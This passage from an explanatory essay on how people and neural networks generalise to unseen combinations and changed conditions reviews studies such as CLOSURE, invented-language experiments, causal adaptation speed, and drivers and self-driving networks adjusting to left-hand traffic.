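Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019), in *CLOSURE*, looked for the same weakness in a richer language than SCAN, which is very small. They started from CLEVR, a dataset of questions about computer-generated pictures of cubes, balls and cylinders. Some CLEVR questions identify an object by what it shares with another, as in "the cube that is the same size as the brown cube". Others ask for a comparison, such as whether two objects have the same colour, but these never contain "same size as" phrases.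 Bahdanau and colleagues combined these and other kinds of question to make seven tests whose questions have zero probability under the CLEVR distribution. The pictures came from the same distribution as CLEVR's.

They tested several systems that had reported accuracies of 97% to 99.8% on CLEVR. MAC is a neural network that goes from the picture and question to the answer without an explicit plan. NS-VQA uses a recurrent network to translate the question into a short program, which hand-written software then runs on a description of the picture. The table gives their average accuracy before and after further training on 36 examples from each test. In this further training, NS-VQA was given the answers but not the correct programs.

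| New place for a "same … as" phrase | MAC, before → after | NS-VQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Around a phrase about position | 99.0% → 99.0% | 98.3% → 100% |
| Inside a phrase about position | 76.8% → 95.6% | 97.3% → 99.9% |
| In a comparison with a simply described object | 65.3% → 80.7% | 96.1% → 100% |
| In a comparison with an object described by position | 66.2% → 83.3% | 95.4% → 99.8% |
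| Joined by "or" to a simple description | 75.2% → 91.3% | 69.5% → 99.8% |
| Joined by "or" to a phrase about position | 70.4% → 88.4% | 50.4% → 99.5% |
| Joined by "and" to a phrase about position | 63.7% → 93.0% | 33.3% → 51.2% |

The comparison questions have yes-or-no answers, so MAC's 65% is not far above chance. NS-VQA did well on these questions but badly on those with "and" and "or". Its hand-written software can run any valid program, so its weak point was translating questions into programs, a task much like SCAN. After the 36 examples it still failed on "and", because its search for programs never came across the right ones. When Bahdanau and colleagues supplied the programs for the examples, its accuracy rose to 100% on all seven tests.

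CLOSURE tested networks built from separately trained modules, one for each step of a program. An existing version did worse on six of the seven tests than on similar CLEVR questions, even when given the correct programs. Dividing a network into modules therefore didn't guarantee that the modules would work in new combinations.

### People and an invented language

Lake and Baroni suspected that people would find the "jump" test easy, but English speakers already know how verbs work. In *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) therefore gave people a small invented language. Each instruction was a string of made-up words, and the correct response was a row of coloured circles.

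Four of the words stood for colours, so "dax" might mean red and "lug" blue. Three others were functions. One tripled the colour before it, so "dax fep" meant red, red, red. Another arranged two colours in an alternating pattern. The third, "kiki", swapped what came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red. One colour word appeared only on its own in the study examples, like "jump" in SCAN, but was then used in every test instruction.

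People saw two examples of each function, which stayed on the screen during the test. They gave exactly the right row of circles for 84.3% of new instructions with a single function, 76.0% of instructions that combined functions, and 72.5% of instructions longer and more complex than any they had studied. These figures exclude people who failed attention checks or didn't pass the study phase. Without exclusions, accuracy on single functions was 72.0%. No recurrent network trained on the same 14 study examples got more than 2.5% right.

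People's mistakes followed clear patterns. About a quarter came from treating every word, including the functions, as the name of a single colour. In instructions with "kiki", 23.3% of the errors came from joining the two sides without swapping them. In both cases, people replaced the actual rule with a simpler one they already seemed to expect.

A second experiment tested such expectations with questions that had no single correct answer. In one, people had to say what "zup" means, given that "dax" means red and only red and blue circles were available. Eighteen of 22 answered with a single blue circle. People were less likely to avoid red when they saw examples that contradicted the assumption that different words have different meanings, or when more colours were available. In a third experiment, people got no examples, but 17 of 29 still gave each word its own single colour and kept the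 colours in the same order as the words.

These expectations are an inductive bias, and they explain much of people's success. Someone who treats an instruction as an indivisible whole has no basis for answering a new one. The bias can also mislead people, as it did with the functions. It makes the comparison with the networks rather uneven, because the networks started with random parameters and saw 14 examples, whereas the adults had been using language for decades.

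One response is to build a suitable bias into the network. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) reports that a network designed for this kind of generalisation scored higher than people on one part of the same task. This shows that a neural network can match people's results on that part, although its designers already knew what kind of generalisation the task required.

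### Practice on many small languages

Another response is to let the network learn the bias through practice. Lake and Baroni suggested in their SCAN paper that a network might discover general rules if it trained in many environments with similar rules. They followed up on this idea in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, published in *Nature* in 2023.

*Compositional-ARC* (2025) describes a method called *meta-learning for compositionality*. The network is a transformer, the type used in current language models. In each task, it gets a few example instructions in a made-up language, along with their meanings. It has to work out the rules that connect them and then interpret new instructions in that language. Memorising that "dax" means red doesn't help if it means blue in the next task, so to do well across tasks, the network has to learn how to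 infer meanings and rules from the examples.

Practising on many languages makes the comparison with people fairer, because the network also brings relevant experience to a new language, but it changes the training distribution. For a network that learns a single language, an instruction that combines "zup" with "fep" can have zero probability in training. A network that practises on many languages has often had to combine a word and a function that it had never seen together in that language. If the new language comes from the same generator as the practice languages, the task as a whole is inside the support of the training distribution. Good performance then shows that training can teach a network to recombine parts, which matters for the claim that neural networks cannot do this. It doesn't show that the network could handle a kind of rule that none of its practice languages contained.

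People may also learn to recombine words through practice. Children hear thousands of verbs combined with "twice" and "slowly", so adults who combine a new verb such as "dax" with "twice" have already practised that kind of combination.

### More data and more variety

If practice can teach recombination, perhaps enough ordinary training data can too. Experiments with smaller networks suggest that the variety of the data matters more than the quantity.

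In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained a network to follow instructions in a simulated room. It learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift the others, it did so almost perfectly. Negation was harder. The network practised instructions such as "find a box" with every object, but "find a not box" with only some. In the test, it heard "not" with one of the remaining words and had to choose between two objects. After practising "not" with six words, it was right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With 40 words it reached 60%, and with 100 words 78%. Hill and colleagues suspect that the network trained on six words had learned "not a box" to mean one of the other five objects, rather than anything except a box.

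The network's view of the room also affected its accuracy. In a task about putting objects on a bed, networks in the three-dimensional room got 63% of new combinations right, compared with 40% for networks shown a flat grid from above. When the researchers centred the grid view on the network's position, accuracy rose to 60%. Each object's appearance then changed as the network moved, which may have helped the network recognise objects in new settings.

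del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, separated variety from quantity more directly. They trained a transformer on pictures like those in CLEVR, along with descriptions that had some words blanked out. One of its tasks was to fill in an object's shape. The training pictures left out certain combinations of colour and shape for cubes and cylinders, and the test used exactly these combinations.

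With eight colours, the network almost always identified shapes correctly in familiar combinations of colour and shape, but almost always got them wrong in new ones. Random guessing among the three shapes would have been right a third of the time, so to do so much worse, the network must have learned to rely on colour. If all the purple objects in training were balls and cylinders, for instance, it might learn never to call a purple object a cube.

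As with the French video, more training data of the same kind didn't help, and it even made the results slightly worse. But when del Río and colleagues increased the number of colours from 8 to 216, accuracy on the new combinations rose by 89 percentage points (a figure caption in the paper gives 86). With 216 colours, a network trained on a quarter of the pictures did far better than the eight-colour network trained on all of them.

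The new combinations were still absent from training, so the greater variety must have changed the network's inductive bias. Del Río and colleagues suggest that it is easy to memorise which shapes go with eight colours, but that with 216 it becomes easier to recognise shape separately from colour. In support of this, they found that networks generalised better when an object's colour was less predictive of its shape. Other ways of weakening the link between colour and shape helped less. Randomly shifting the colours in a picture improved generalisation by up to 15 points. Limiting each picture to three colours helped by a similar amount, but made the network worse at naming colours.

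It is not clear how far this applies to much larger models. Del Río and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger and more complex training data improved compositional generalisation in language models. But a larger collection of text or pictures from the web usually contains more variety as well as more examples, so either could explain an improvement. It is also hard to establish that a combination has zero probability in such a collection, whereas in the experiments with SCAN and coloured shapes, researchers knew exactly what they had removed. A convincing test would have to control a large model's training data, or use words and rules invented after its training ended.

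### When the parts are not enough

Recombination can't supply a missing part. If the café starts selling oysters, the prices of cake and brandy don't determine what a coffee with oysters will cost. In the invented language, nobody could have known which colour "zup" stood for without seeing it at least once.

The rule for combining the parts also has to hold in the new case. It fails when one ball hides another, and it may fail when two drugs affect the same process in the body. In a story with different laws of physics, the rule itself may have changed.

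In Bengio's example, a driver may know headrests and car windows well and still not think of using a headrest to break a window. To predict how the two would interact, she needs to know that a hard, narrow object can shatter glass, which she may have learned from hammers or stones. She can apply this rule to the headrest only if she thinks of it as a hard object with metal rods and not just as part of a seat.

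Allowing some interactions but not others is a useful middle ground. Suppose that pairs of the café's 20 extras can interact, but larger groups have no special prices of their own. The prices of all orders with at most two extras then determine the rest. There are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 such orders, about ten times as many as pure additivity requires but still a tiny fraction of the million possible orders. They include the order of cake and brandy, so the owner no longer has to guess c. The owner still cannot tell from these 211 prices whether three extras together have a special price.

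## When a hidden variable changes

A French driver who arrives in Britain already knows what lanes, junctions and oncoming cars are, and most of the rules connecting them are the same as in France. The country has changed, and it is a hidden variable that had the same value throughout her training.

Let z be the hidden variable, x everything the driver observes, and P(x | z) the probability of x given z. All her experience comes from P(x | z = France), under which left-hand traffic has zero probability, but it is ordinary under P(x | z = Britain).

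Writing the world this way helps because many rules don't depend on z. Take the side that traffic keeps to, whether it is raining, and how far a car travels after the driver brakes. If rain has no effect on which side people drive on, then

P(side, rain, braking distance | z) = P(side | z) · P(rain | z) · P(braking distance | rain).

The last factor doesn't contain z, because a wet road lengthens the braking distance as much in Kent as in Normandy. The driver has to work out the value of z, but she can reuse every mechanism that doesn't depend on it.

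### Working out the value

In the earlier example, the driver gave "traffic here keeps left" a prior of one in a million, and four cars on the left made her about 99% sure of it. If her prior is 1% and each car again multiplies the odds by 99, she needs only two. The first takes her from 1% to 50%, and the second to 99%.

Her other predictions change too, including those about things she hasn't seen yet. Once she infers from two cars that traffic keeps left, she can predict that roundabouts run clockwise and that the nearest cars will come from the right when she steps off the kerb.

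But to calculate the figure of 99, she needs to know how cars would behave under a value of z that she has never experienced. In this case she can picture French traffic in a mirror. A learner that had no idea what left-hand traffic would look like couldn't do the calculation.

She also needs to consider the right hidden variables. Perhaps roadworks have sent all the traffic on this street over to the left. If she gives that a prior of 1% too, and it predicts the cars equally well, then after two cars each explanation has a probability of just under 50%. She can't distinguish them by watching more cars on the same street, but she can by watching one car on the next street. The difference matters because if the cause is roadworks, she should go back to the right after them.

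### Being told the value

The clerk at the car-hire desk can save her the trouble by mentioning that people drive on the left here. Under Bayes' rule, the clerk's remark is one more piece of evidence. If clerks say this 99% of the time where it is true and 0.01% of the time where it is false, hearing it multiplies her odds that people drive on the left by 9,900 and raises the probability from 1% to about 99%.

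With these numbers, one sentence is as informative as seeing two cars. Its main advantage is that she gets it before she starts driving, so she can use it in a zero-shot test. A sentence can also describe a rule whose effects she would rarely see. In most of the United States, for example, drivers on an ordinary two-lane road must stop when an oncoming school bus lets children off, and a visitor might drive for weeks before encountering this.

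How much she can infer from the sentence depends on how she has organised her knowledge. If she learned "keep right", "overtake on the left" and "roundabouts run anticlockwise" as separate facts, the clerk has corrected only one of them. If she represents overtaking and roundabouts as consequences of the side people drive on, the clerk has corrected all three. Watching the traffic, though, can reveal differences that nobody thought to mention.

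People can often explain a change in a single sentence, and Goyal and Bengio take this as a strong clue that most changes start in only one or a few variables. But I'd expect any sentence to mention few variables, and Bengio himself said in his 2020 lecture that this is true "by construction". Changes that would take a whole book to explain may be common too, but people don't describe them in passing.

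### Localised change

*Localised change* is the assumption that a shift in the world comes from a change in one or a few variables or mechanisms. Bengio illustrated it in the same lecture with a pair of dark glasses. When he puts them on, every pixel changes, but a description of the situation in words changes by a single bit: he is now wearing dark glasses.

The same change can be localised in one representation and widespread in another. Suppose a camera with a million pixels is placed behind glasses that let through a fixed share t of the light. If a white wall that normally has brightness 200 now has brightness 40, then t is 0.2, and a bus that used to have brightness 150 should now have brightness 30. A learner with a variable for the glasses can work this out from one familiar wall, whereas a learner that treats every pixel separately has a million values to relearn.

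Goyal and Bengio argue that localised change is plausible because actions happen at a particular place and time. Someone who locks a door in a maze directly changes only the door, even if everybody inside now needs a different route. The argument fits the driver's move to Britain less neatly. The flight changes one variable, the country, but many rules depend on it, from which side of the road to drive on to the units on speed limit signs.

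*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2021) states a version of the assumption called the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis. The hypothesis is that when a distribution is written as a product of causal mechanisms, as in the braking distance formula, small changes in the distribution "should usually not affect all factors simultaneously". The word "usually" allows for exceptions, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how small a change has to be.

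Their example uses the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries, but the stations may be at different altitudes. Suppose that in both countries 90% of low stations and 20% of high stations are warm. If half of Austria's stations are low, then 82% of its warm stations are low. If only a fifth of Switzerland's stations are low, then 53% of its warm stations are low. The same rule for predicting temperature from altitude therefore works in both countries, but predicting altitude from temperature requires a different rule in each.

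### Counting the numbers that change

The advantage of the causal direction grows with the number of possible values. Suppose the type of weather (A) causes the amount of traffic (B), and each has ten possible values. P(A) has nine free parameters, because its ten probabilities must sum to 1. P(B | A) has nine for each type of weather, or 90 in total, so the whole model has 99.

The model P(B)P(A | B) also has 99 numbers and can describe exactly the same distributions. But if the weather changes and people respond to it as before, only the nine numbers in P(A) change in the causal model. In the other model, all 99 can change, because Bayes' rule gives

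P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B),

and both P(A) and P(B) are now different.

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, tested whether a model adapts faster when fewer of its parameters need to change. They trained a causal model, P(A)P(B | A), and a reverse model, P(B)P(A | B), on plenty of data from one distribution, where the two predict equally well. Then they changed P(A), left P(B | A) alone, and updated both models after each new example. They repeated this for 100 training distributions with 100 changes each. The causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and the reverse model eventually caught up.

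Bengio and colleagues also used the speed of adaptation to discover which variable was the cause. The learner started with even odds on the two causal directions and revised them after each short episode of adaptation, without information about what had changed. Within 500 episodes, it gave a probability of almost 1 that A caused B. In a further experiment, the learner received only two mixtures of A and B and found the angle that separated them. Bengio and colleagues call this a first step, since they used only two variables and an encoder with one adjustable number.

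The experiment measures adaptation, so it provides little evidence about zero-shot performance. Before the first new example, both models describe the old distribution and make identical predictions. The causal model would have an immediate advantage if someone told the learner the new P(A), because the learner could replace those nine numbers and keep the other 90. With the other model, the learner would first have to compute P(B | A), and would need to know that this was the part to keep.

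The changes in P(A) also didn't introduce values of A that had been impossible before. If snow had never fallen in training, the nine numbers for traffic in snow would be arbitrary, and knowing that weather affects traffic wouldn't be enough to determine them.

### When the causal model is slower

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, showed that counting numbers doesn't fully explain the result. The models learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each example. The usual guarantees for this method depend on how far the parameters have to move, rather than on how many of them there are. For these models, the expected error after T examples is at most

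(δ/c + 4c) / (2√T),

where c controls the size of the adjustments and δ is the sum of the squared distances that the parameters have to move. Only δ differs between the two models.

If the cause changes and each variable has K values, δ is at least K times as large for the non-causal model as for the causal one. With ten values, it is at least ten times as large, which is similar to the ratio of 99 to 9.

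The result can reverse if the effect changes. Suppose the city introduces permits that fix the amount of traffic whatever the weather. The causal model stores a separate distribution of traffic for each of the K types of weather, so it has to learn the new distribution K times. The other model stores the distribution of traffic, P(B), only once. It also has to unlearn the connection between traffic and weather, but how far it must move to do this doesn't depend on how much traffic the permits allow. If the new distribution is far enough from the old ones, the causal model has to move further.

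Le Priol and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 20 values and 100 randomly chosen distributions. The causal model adapted faster when the cause changed, and the non-causal model adapted faster, by a smaller margin, when the effect changed. With an equal mix of both changes, the causal model was faster. But when they generated the original distributions so that many probabilities were close to zero, the causal model was only slightly faster after a change in the cause, and neither model was consistently faster after a change in the effect.

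Later comparisons also suggest a modest advantage. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other modular models, although the causal models' updates were concentrated in the modules that the change affected. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) describes a case in which models of the two directions adapt equally fast, because the only distribution that changes is one that both models store in the same form.

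### One hidden change, many visible ones

Localised changes between environments can help a learner find the causes. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, prove that a learner can use these changes to identify the whole causal structure with high probability if the hypothesis holds. In the weather station example, altitude is the better explanation of the cause because only the distribution of altitudes has to change at the border, whereas both of the model's factors would have to change if temperature were the cause.

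Generalising becomes harder if the variable that changed is missing from the data. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) shows that a change in one unmeasured variable typically appears as simultaneous changes in every mechanism that depends on it directly. If a learner records the side of the road people drive on, the direction of roundabouts and the position of the steering wheel, but not the country, Britain seems to differ from France in three separate ways.

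The way people collect data can produce an even wider pattern of changes. If an insurer that records only crashes costing over €500 raises that minimum to €5,000, average speeds in its records will probably go up and the weather may look worse, although nothing has changed on the roads.

Nanavati and colleagues use these patterns to find out what is wrong with a dataset. Their algorithm looks for groups of variables whose mechanisms tend to change together. If a group includes most of the variables' own causes, as speed and weather are causes of the damage in the insurer's records, the algorithm attributes the changes to selection, and otherwise to a hidden common cause. It did much better than five existing methods on synthetic data, and it distinguished the two problems in a case study of signalling in cells. But it needs data from several contexts, so it wouldn't work on a dataset from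 France alone, which contains no changes to compare. It also assumes that the underlying changes are independent and that each mechanism usually stays the same from one context to another.

Other methods try to locate the change directly. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) looks for the hidden variables whose mechanisms have shifted without reconstructing the whole hidden model. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) tests small sets of observed features, reweighting the training data each time so that those features match the test data. Reweighting can't create examples of a value that never occurred in training.

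The theory by Kong and colleagues covers test cases outside the training support. They divide the hidden variables into a part c that stays within its training range and a part s that leaves it, and ask when a learner can recover c from a single new picture. If s affects only a limited part of the picture, such as the background, the learner can recover c however much s changes. For example, a cow is still recognisable on the moon. If s affects every pixel, as a camera angle does, the change has to be moderate and the categories must be easy to tell apart, because a cat seen from behind might look like some other animal.

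Like a change of camera angle, putting on dark glasses changes only one hidden variable, but if the glasses are dark enough, the wearer can't recognise anything. So a localised change isn't sufficient for recognition, because the picture also has to retain enough evidence about everything that stayed the same.

Kong and colleagues used these ideas to modify two existing methods for adapting an image classifier to new pictures, and report that both improved. However, their theory requires the correct answer to depend only on c. It could apply to recognising a pedestrian on a British street, but not to choosing a side of the road, because the right choice depends on the variable that has changed.

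### Variables that never varied

So far, the driver has known which rules depend on the country, but she can't have learned this from driving in France. In Britain, people drive on the other side of the road and the steering wheel is on the other side of the car, but the pedals are in the same order as in France. If she mirrored everything, she would press the clutch when she wanted to accelerate.

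Suppose ten regularities of French driving may each depend on the country or not. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and all of them fit the French data perfectly. If we assume that at most two regularities depend on the country, only 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 combinations remain. Assuming localised change therefore narrows the choice a great deal, but doesn't determine which of the 56 is right.

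She needs experience of more countries rather than more drives. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much this helps. If k of n other countries treat a red light differently from France, and the countries are comparable, the rule estimates a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next country will too. After nine countries with no difference, this is 1/11, or about 9%. With no other countries it is 1/2, which is the rule's starting assumption, and another million drives in France would not change it.

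*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) distinguishes variation in a cause from variation in a mechanism. In ten years of driving data from France, the weather varies enough to show how braking depends on rain. But the rule about which side to drive on never changes, so the data can't show what that rule depends on.

A learner can therefore handle a new value of a variable that has varied much more easily than a change in one that never has. Someone who has driven in ten countries doesn't know the rules of an eleventh, but she knows that signs and speed limits tend to differ and that pedals don't. She can still miss a change in a rule that was the same in all ten. For example, a driver who knows only France and Britain may not expect that in most of the United States she can turn right at a red light after stopping.

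No one has ever experienced gravity that repels, so someone reading a story in which it does cannot tell from experience what else would change. She will expect dropped balls to rise, but she may not realise that candle flames point upwards only because gravity pulls cool air down more strongly than hot air. A physicist can work this out from a theory in which gravity is a variable.

Even slight variation can help establish such a theory. Gravity is about 0.5% stronger at the poles than at the equator, so a pendulum clock that keeps time at the pole would lose nearly four minutes a day at the equator, while a spring-driven clock would not. This shows which clock depends on gravity. Predicting what either would do if gravity were reversed still requires a formula that holds far beyond the range of the measurements.

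A sentence can also tell a listener about a variable that has never changed in her experience. When a French child hears that the British drive on the left, she learns both that the side can vary and what it is in Britain. The sentence doesn't mention pedals or braking distances, but as an adult she can make a good guess about them if she knows that governments make traffic rules, manufacturers design pedals, and physics determines how a car brakes. She knows this partly because she has seen or heard of countries that differ in other ways, such as their money and school holidays.

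## Driving in a country with other traffic rules

A driver who crosses a border has to change some of her rules and keep the rest. Cars still steer and brake the same way, and collisions are still worth avoiding. The side of the road changes at some borders, and the signs, speed limits and priority rules change at many more. Rules can also differ within a country. In San Francisco, for example, drivers may turn right at a red light, but in New York City they may not unless a sign allows it.

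Some differences are customs rather than rules. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) mentions the "Pittsburgh left", in which oncoming drivers let a driver waiting to turn left go first when the light turns green. An oncoming visitor who knows only the written rules would drive straight into the turning car's path.

Whether a rule still works abroad can depend on how the driver has stored it. British drivers look right as they approach a roundabout, because that is where the traffic comes from. In Poland it comes from the left, so "look right" fails there, but "look towards the approaching traffic" still works. As with the two rules for French roads, we can tell which one a driver follows only when they drive abroad.

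### Crashes among visiting drivers

Crash records suggest that driving on the unfamiliar side of the road is dangerous, but they don't show how dangerous. Thompson and Sabik, in *Allocation of attention in familiar and unfamiliar traffic scenarios*, cite a 1997 study from Greece, where people drive on the right. Tourists from keep-left countries were 2.5 times as likely to be involved in a crash as tourists from keep-right countries. They also cite figures of 22.0 per 100,000 for international visitors and 10.8 for residents in Oceania, where traffic keeps left.

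The Greek comparison is more informative because both groups were tourists. Visitors differ from residents in more than the side of the road they are used to. For example, they are driving on unfamiliar roads, which carries its own risk. In a study of road deaths in the United States that Thompson and Sabik describe, rural roads were more dangerous than urban ones, and the difference was greater for city dwellers who had travelled to the countryside, even though they had not changed sides of the road.

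Even the Greek figure is hard to interpret without knowing how far each group drove. If the tourists from keep-left countries had also driven 2.5 times as far, their risk per kilometre would have been the same. A good estimate would need crashes per kilometre, broken down by the side people drive on at home and the time since they arrived. Such data are scarce, and Thompson and Sabik note that there are often no figures for tourists and that existing records tend to leave out non-fatal crashes.

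*The Influence of Familiarity with Traffic Regulations on Road Safety* (Alqurashi, Alyamani et al., 2025) cites a report from New Zealand, where traffic keeps left. Among overseas drivers there, those from keep-right countries were the main group in head-on collisions caused by driving on the wrong side. The paper also cites an analysis of crashes in Japan, in which drivers unfamiliar with the rules were more likely to make mistakes about them, while local drivers more often broke speed limits.

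Surveys differ widely on how common such mistakes are. In a 2008 British government survey cited by Thompson and Sabik, 31% of UK residents admitted driving on the wrong side of the road overseas, and 10% admitted going the wrong way round a roundabout. In the AA's *Driving abroad survey 2022* (2022), only 5% said they had drifted to the left, and 3% reported a near miss. The questions may have differed, and both surveys rely on people noticing a mistake and remembering it.

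### Knowing a rule and following it

Alqurashi and colleagues recruited 55 men for a driving simulator study. Of these, 21 had only ever driven on the left and 34 only on the right. The researchers explained the Australian rules for intersections and roundabouts and gave everyone up to ten minutes of practice. All the men then drove the same simulated Australian route, which had three intersections and three roundabouts.

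Of the 34 men who were used to driving on the right, 26 tried to get into the simulator on the passenger's side. None of the other participants did. The 26 men had just been told about keeping left, so ignorance about the simulated country can't explain their mistake.

At the junctions, the researchers counted five kinds of mistake: approaching in the wrong lane, leaving in the wrong lane, not signalling, speeding and driving against the traffic flow. The visiting keep-right drivers averaged 6.3 mistakes and the local keep-left drivers 4.9. More than half of this difference came from driving against the flow. The keep-left drivers never did it, while the keep-right drivers did it about 0.8 times each on average, or at roughly one junction in eight. The groups didn't differ significantly in any of the other four kinds of mistake.

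The simulated roads were empty, which probably made this mistake more common. A driver who follows the rule "keep to the side that other traffic keeps to" can't apply it when there is no other traffic. The groups may also have differed in other habits. For example, 59% of the keep-right drivers failed to fasten their seatbelts, compared with 24% of the keep-left drivers, although a seatbelt is equally useful on either side of the road. All the participants were right-handed men, which may matter because Alyamani, Kavakli and Smith found in *Vehand* that left- and mixed-handed drivers made significantly fewer errors in a simulator with unfamiliar traffic rules.

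Thompson and Sabik studied where drivers direct their attention. They showed 28 students with UK driving licences 20 video clips of cars approaching roundabouts in Greater Manchester, followed by 20 from a town in Poland. After each clip, the students judged whether it was safe to enter. Half had first read a leaflet explaining how driving on the right differs from driving on the left.

The students judged 91% of the British clips correctly and 86% of the Polish ones. This is a small drop, but about half of the students had driven on the right before. They also found the task easy, rating its difficulty below 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Everyone saw the British clips first, so practice should have helped with the Polish ones. Without that practice, the drop might have been slightly larger.

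An eye tracker recorded how often the students looked at each side of the roundabout. In the British clips, both groups mostly looked right. In the Polish clips, the students who had read the leaflet switched to the left, with 33% of their fixations there and 13% on the right. The others looked at the two sides more evenly, with 26% of their fixations on one side and 20% on the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. (The paper's text puts the 26% on the right, but its averages for the two groups combined are only correct if the 26% was on the left.) The students without the leaflet seem to have partly adapted, as if some were following "look right" and others "look towards the traffic", or as if each were following a mix of the two.

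The leaflet changed where people looked but didn't significantly improve their judgements. Thompson and Sabik suggest that a moving car attracts attention wherever it appears, so people notice it anyway in a simple clip. A driver who also has to change gear, read signs and stay in her lane might miss it, so the leaflet could matter more on a real road than in the laboratory, but this experiment can't show that.

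Thompson and Sabik attribute the mistakes to habit. A familiar scene triggers a habit, which then runs without deliberate thought. A Polish roundabout looks much like a British one, so it triggers the habit learned in Britain. On this account, a visitor is most at risk where the new country looks most like home. She can override the habit by thinking about what she is doing, but this takes effort, and she first has to realise that the habit no longer applies.

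Well-timed reminders may help drivers. *Situation Awareness Levels to Evaluate the Usability* reports a simulator study in which feedback designed around drivers' awareness of their situation significantly reduced errors at roundabouts and intersections under unfamiliar traffic rules.

People can apply a new rule just from being told it, as Goyal and Bengio noted, but they don't forget the old rule and can go back to following it when they stop paying attention.

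### Practising on a map of the new city

A self-driving car trained on human drives from one country has a similar problem, and nobody can simply tell it the new rule. Developers usually record human drivers in the new place and train the car on those recordings. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether their method, NOMAD, could use a map instead of those recordings.

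They used nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives from the United States and Singapore. They took 4,000 nine-second scenarios from each city and set aside 800 from each for testing. They trained a neural network to imitate the human drivers in Boston, where traffic keeps right. Then they tested it in a simulator on scenarios from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. A car succeeded if it got close enough to its goal within the nine seconds.

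The Boston network succeeded in 42% of the Singapore scenarios. NOMAD then adapted it as follows:

1. A program takes a map of Singapore's lanes and places cars on them at random, giving each a starting speed and a goal further along its route. It makes eight such scenes for each section of map, or 25,600 in all.
2. Copies of the same network drive all the cars in a scene at once, so each learns by interacting with the others. This is called *self-play*.
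3. A car gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
4. A penalty discourages the network from departing from its Boston behaviour.

The penalty for a given situation is

0.08 × Σ p_Boston(a) · ln[p_Boston(a) / p_new(a)],

where the sum runs over the possible actions a, and p_Boston(a) and p_new(a) are the probabilities that the original and the adapted networks give to each. If the network behaves as it did in Boston, the penalty is zero. Suppose that in Boston it passed an obstacle on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. Reversing these preferences costs 0.08 × (0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9), or about 0.14. The network therefore tends to keep its old habits except where changing them brings enough extra reward, which is a way of building in the assumption that most of driving stays the same.

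After a billion steps of practice, the adapted network usually succeeded in over 90% of the test scenarios. Wang and colleagues also did the reverse, adapting a Singapore-trained network to Boston. The table shows success rates for both directions.

| Network trained on human drives in | Home city | Other city | Other city, mirrored | Other city, after NOMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% | 44.0% | 92.3% |
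| Singapore | 55.5% | 36.7% | 38.2% | 86.4% |

The Boston network succeeded in only 56% of scenarios in Boston itself, as the first column shows. Moving to Singapore lowered its success rate by about 14 percentage points, whereas NOMAD raised it by 50. Much of the improvement must therefore come from practice making a mediocre driver better, rather than from reversing the drop caused by the move.

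A comparison by Wang and colleagues helps to separate the two. They gave the Boston network the same kind of practice in Boston and then tested it in Singapore. It did better than the network without practice but much worse than the one that had practised on the Singapore map, so the local map matters. Adding 3,200 recorded human drives from Singapore to the training improved only modestly on NOMAD.

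Driving on the other side of the road accounts for little of the Boston network's drop in performance in Singapore. Flipping the Singapore map so that traffic keeps right recovered only 1.7 of the 13.5 points lost (mirrored column). Singapore's lanes are also often narrower, and its junctions have different layouts. Before adaptation, the Boston network failed by leaving the road in 36% of all Singapore scenarios and by colliding in only 4%. NOMAD reduced both to below 1%. It brought similar gains when the network moved from Boston to Pittsburgh, where traffic also keeps right.

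Even so, some of the failures did come from driving on the side of the road learned in training. In one Boston scene, the Singapore-trained network kept its four cars to the left. One car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. A third drifted left off the road. None of the four reached its goal. After NOMAD, all four kept right through the same curve and reached their goals. A Boston-trained network made the opposite mistake in Singapore, where two cars drifted right and collided.

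The network learns to keep left in Singapore because the map records the direction of traffic in each lane. The reward has no term for which side of the road a car drives on. But the program places every car in a lane, facing the direction of traffic, with a goal further along the route, so a network that strays to the other side tends to meet oncoming cars.

After this practice, left-hand traffic is inside the support of the network's training distribution, so only the 42% is a zero-shot result. NOMAD shows that the support can also be extended without recorded drives. The network gets what is new about the city from a map and what stays the same, such as the fact that two cars can't be in the same place, from the simulator.

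The claim that NOMAD uses no human driving data from the new city holds only for the recorded paths of individual cars. Wang and colleagues estimated the city's traffic density from its recorded scenarios and, because their map had no speed limits, used the highest starting speed recorded on each section of road instead. They argue that traffic sensors and posted limits would work just as well. Large errors in the density affected the results, but moderate ones made almost no difference.

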